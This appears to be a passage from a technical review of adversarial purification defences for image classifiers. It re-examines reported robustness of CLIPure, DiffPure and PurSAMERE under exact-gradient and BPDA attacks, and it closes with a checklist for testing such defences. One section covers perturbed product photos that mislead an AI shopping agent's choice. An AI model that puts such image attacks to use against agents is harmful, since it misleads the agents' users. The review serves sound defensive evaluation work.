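CLIPure-Cos is no more robust than CLIP alone. The appendix text gives its CIFAR-10 accuracy as 3.32%, slightly different from the table. CLIPure-Diff resists this attack, but BPDA, a better-informed one, reduced its accuracy to 0.1%. Zhang and colleagues had originally reported 94.6% for it under BPDA, so that test must have been faulty too. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, warn more generally that attacks which leave out higher-order gradients can make purifiers that optimise at test time look much more robust than they are.

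The appendix still calls CLIPure-Diff the state of the art, which is defensible only for attackers who can't use gradients. Even then, the claim depends on a doubtful comparison with FARE and TeCoA, two adversarially trained versions of CLIP. In the new results, both have a clean accuracy of 95.51% on CIFAR-10, the same as CLIPure-Cos, but in the original results they had 77.7% and 79.6%. The new test seems to have used ordinary CLIP in their place.

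There is no corrected figure to replace the 72.6% on ImageNet. The old numbers also appear in other papers. *MANI-Pure* (2025), a later diffusion purifier, lists CLIPure as a CIFAR-10 baseline with at least 83% accuracy under every attack it reports.

### Why CLIPure-Cos changes almost nothing

CLIPure-Cos fails because of its geometry. Let u be the image embedding and b the embedding of the blank caption, both scaled to length 1. The embedding u is the sum of a part along b and a part at right angles to b. Captions such as "a photo of a cat" are all about equally similar to the blank caption, so the label depends mainly on the direction of the part at right angles.

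The gradient of the cosine similarity is b − (u·b)u, which lies in the plane containing u and b. A step along it can lengthen, shorten or reverse the part of u perpendicular to b, but cannot turn that part towards another class. CLIPure-Cos therefore has almost no way to change "frog" back to "ship", whatever its step size.

With the published step size of 30, each step reverses the part of u at right angles to b. Suppose u starts with 0.20 along b and 0.98 at right angles. After one step and rescaling, the two parts are 0.99 and −0.17, and after two steps they are 0.36 and 0.93. The method takes ten steps, an even number, so the embedding ends up on its original side and CLIP gives nearly the same label as before. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high clean accuracy to this oscillation. The oscillation also explains why attacked images keep their wrong labels.

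### Exact gradients cut DiffPure's accuracy by more than a third

The DiffPure paper reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 8/255, with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier. Its attack estimated the gradient with the adjoint method, which saves memory but is only approximate. Computing the exact gradient normally requires storing the calculations for every denoising step.

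The attack in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* saves memory by storing only the intermediate images and the random noise. On the backward pass, it recomputes one denoising step at a time, starting from the last, and multiplies the gradients together. This takes more computation but needs only enough memory for a single step. With 20 noise draws per attack step, the attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 45.69%.

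Averaging DiffPure's predictions over 50 purification runs raised clean accuracy from 89.00% to 93.33% but lowered robust accuracy further, to 42.75%. A single run sometimes labels an attacked image correctly by chance, and averaging removes this effect. Robust accuracy for a purifier that used an energy-based model, another kind of generative model, fell from 7.84% with one run to 6.08% with 50. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a separate re-estimate of 45.83% for diffusion purification, close to DiffPure's single-run figure.

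PGD averaged over noise draws is a more effective attack on diffusion purifiers than AutoAttack, according to Dou and colleagues. They note that several studies have found AutoAttack to overestimate these purifiers' robustness.

Diffusion purifiers do even worse if the attacker can predict their random noise. Hoang and colleagues list earlier results in which such attacks cut the accuracy of one version of DiffPure from 85.94% on clean images to 16.8%, and that of another from 88.38% to 4.98%. Much of the protection therefore seems to depend on noise the attacker can't predict. A deployed system can draw new noise for every image, so these figures are pessimistic for most uses.

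### PurSAMERE still needs a test with exact gradients

Hoang and colleagues designed PurSAMERE to avoid relying on secret noise, so the noise it uses is fixed and the attacker knows it. PurSAMERE adds this noise to copies of an image, removes it with a score model, and measures how far the results are from the image. This error tends to be smaller for images that resemble the training data. PurSAMERE looks for a nearby image with a low error, and prefers one whose neighbours also have low errors, since an isolated minimum may come from a flaw in the score model.

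The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy for three limits on how far the purifier can move an image, measured as straight-line distance with pixel values from 0 to 1. The attacks had a budget of 8/255 and took 20 steps.

| Purification limit | Clean | Defence-unaware PGD | BPDA with known noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18 | 87.88 | 48.17 |
| 2.5 | 88.45 | 86.73 | 63.35 |
| 3 | 85.68 | 84.17 | 69.08 |

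The ranking of the limits depends on what the attacker knows. A limit of 2 is the best choice judged by the first two accuracies alone, but by far the worst against an informed attacker. An attack at 8/255 can move an image by at most 1.74 on this scale, so even the smallest limit is large enough to undo it completely.

With 200 attack steps on 1,000 images, the version with a limit of 3 still scored 67.9%. But both adaptive attacks used the identity version of BPDA, which treats the derivative of a process with 232 noise levels as 1. Croce and colleagues warned about this approximation for purifiers with many steps. PurSAMERE is deterministic, so exact gradients would need no averaging over noise. Until someone tries them, 67.9% is a loose upper bound on accuracy under attack. The classifier was also trained on purified images, so not all of the robustness comes from the purifier.

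### Comparing purifiers with adversarial training

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. It excludes models that use randomness or optimise during classification, because AutoAttack may not work properly on them. This rules out most purifiers, so comparisons with adversarial training usually combine results from different attacks. The CIFAR-10 results below are all at 8/255, and the adversarial training figures are as listed by Zhang and colleagues in 2025.

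| Attack | System | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | Adversarial training with extra images from the diffusion model EDM | 93.4 | 70.9 |
| AutoAttack | Adversarial training with extra images from an older diffusion model | 88.8 | 63.3 |
| Self-tuning PGD, exact gradients, 20 noise draws | DiffPure, one run | 89.0 | 45.7 |
| BPDA, 200 steps, known noise | PurSAMERE | 84.6 | 67.9 |

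Each attack may have missed perturbations that another would find, so these figures don't establish that PurSAMERE is more robust than DiffPure or less robust than the best adversarially trained network. The AutoAttack figures for adversarially trained networks are more trustworthy than those from the identity version of BPDA, because Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack for ordinary differentiable classifiers like these networks, whereas the identity version of BPDA has a record of missing successful perturbations. On ImageNet at 4/255, the most robust adversarially trained network in the same listing scored 59.6% under AutoAttack, with a clean accuracy of 78.9%.

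The clearest evidence on whether purification improves robustness beyond adversarial training alone is still the 2022 re-test. It compared each purified system with the same classifier without purification, and purification made none of the five robust classifiers more robust.

### Purifiers smooth perturbations more than they reverse them

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, found little sign that the purifier removes the perturbation and recovers the original image, as the term "purification" suggests it does. They added random noise of 16/255 to an image five times and recorded how each output value of the purifier changed. They classified a value as purified if it never changed by more than 2/255, and as smooth if it always changed in the same direction even though the noise at that location was positive in some trials and negative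 in others. They classified the rest as sensitive, meaning an attacker might still be able to control them.

In their maps, smooth areas outnumbered purified ones. The purifiers typically weakened the noise by pushing the output in a consistent direction, and rarely restored the response that the clean image produces. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from inspecting maps by eye rather than counting, and from random noise rather than attacks. Smoothing can be enough to correct a label, but it gives no reason to expect the features to return to their clean values.

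The purifiers' sensitive areas overlapped, which suggested that one attack might work on many of them. Wang and colleagues tested this by using a three-step diffusion purifier as a substitute for eight others. They computed each perturbation through the substitute and a ResNet-50 at 4/255, then tested it unchanged on the other purifiers. These perturbations caused errors on 58.0% to 96.2% of ImageNet images, with a mean of 79.5%, compared with a mean of 16.5% for ordinary PGD on the classifier alone. The purifiers also caused errors on 2% to 13% of clean images, so the attack did not cause every error. Still, keeping a purifier's weights secret gives little protection if the attacker can find a similar purifier.

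The same experiment showed the limits of BPDA. Its identity version, averaged over noise draws, caused errors on 81.8% of images behind a simple Gaussian filter but only 15.8% behind DiffPure. The attack with real gradients reached 63.6% against DiffPure. The identity function imitates filters well because their output is close to their input, but it is a poor match for diffusion purifiers, which change even clean images considerably.

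### Do purifiers beat JPEG compression at the same cost?

A purifier should at least do better than simple image processing that loses as much clean accuracy. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* makes this comparison for an AI agent that reads a shop's web page and picks one of five products. The attacker alters the photo of a wrong product by up to 64/255, which is clearly visible but leaves the product recognisable.

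The main purifier in the study is DC-4, a four-step diffusion method that adds more noise to the parts of the page that the agent's model responds to most. The table gives the loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, and the accuracy on 60 attacked pages.

| Defence | Clean accuracy lost | Defence-unaware attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG at quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Colours reduced to 3 bits | 3.0 | 36.7 | not tested |
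| Gaussian noise, 16/255 | 3.4 | 39.6 | 12.1 |
| DC-4 | 3.0 | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| DC-4 with more noise | 5.3 | 89.2 | 80.8 |

DC-4 is clearly better than the simple methods for about the same compute, including against attackers who know the defence. How much accuracy it keeps against those attackers is less certain. With only 60 pages, the 95% interval for its 57.5% accuracy runs from 45% to 70%. The attack also averaged only two noise draws per step, so a stronger one might lower the accuracy.

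These results do not carry over directly to feature matching, because none of the purifiers matches a classifier's feature statistics. But one of them, SSNI, does compare each image's score with a reference from clean images to choose how much noise to add. Smooth, low-frequency perturbations looked like normal content, so they raised the chosen noise level by only about 1%. SSNI's accuracy against the defence-unaware attack was 56.7%, compared with 75.0% for a fixed noise level with the same clean accuracy. A purifier that relies on clean statistics to recognise an attack could fail in the same way.

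### Tests for a defence that matches statistics

The failures above suggest what a new defence of this kind should have to withstand:

1. Attack the classifier alone and pass the perturbation with the highest loss to the full system, even if it did not fool the classifier.
2. Differentiate through every matching step, including the second derivatives. Check some of the gradients by changing the image slightly and measuring how the loss responds.
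3. Try BPDA with several stand-ins for the purifier: the identity function, an average over intermediate images, and a small network trained to imitate it. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a purifier based on image compression did well against attacks that used its own gradients, but collapsed when the attacker used a stand-in network.
4. Add the matching loss to the attack's objective with a range of weights. Also try to give the image the statistics of clean images from a wrong class.
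5. Run Square Attack, which uses only the class scores, and RayS, which uses only the label. If either does better than an attack with gradients, the gradients are probably faulty. This test would have exposed CLIPure-Cos immediately.
6. If the defence is random, average the gradients over many noise draws, and report a separate result for an attacker who knows the noise.
7. If the statistics come from a batch, test an attacker who controls one image and another who controls them all.
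8. Increase the budget and the number of steps, and check that accuracy never rises. On a dataset of car photographs, CLIPure-Diff had scored 65.9% at 2/255 and 66.3% at 4/255, an early warning that Zhang and colleagues had put down to random variation.
9. Compare the result with the classifier alone, and with JPEG compression and added noise at the same clean accuracy, using an attack adapted to each.
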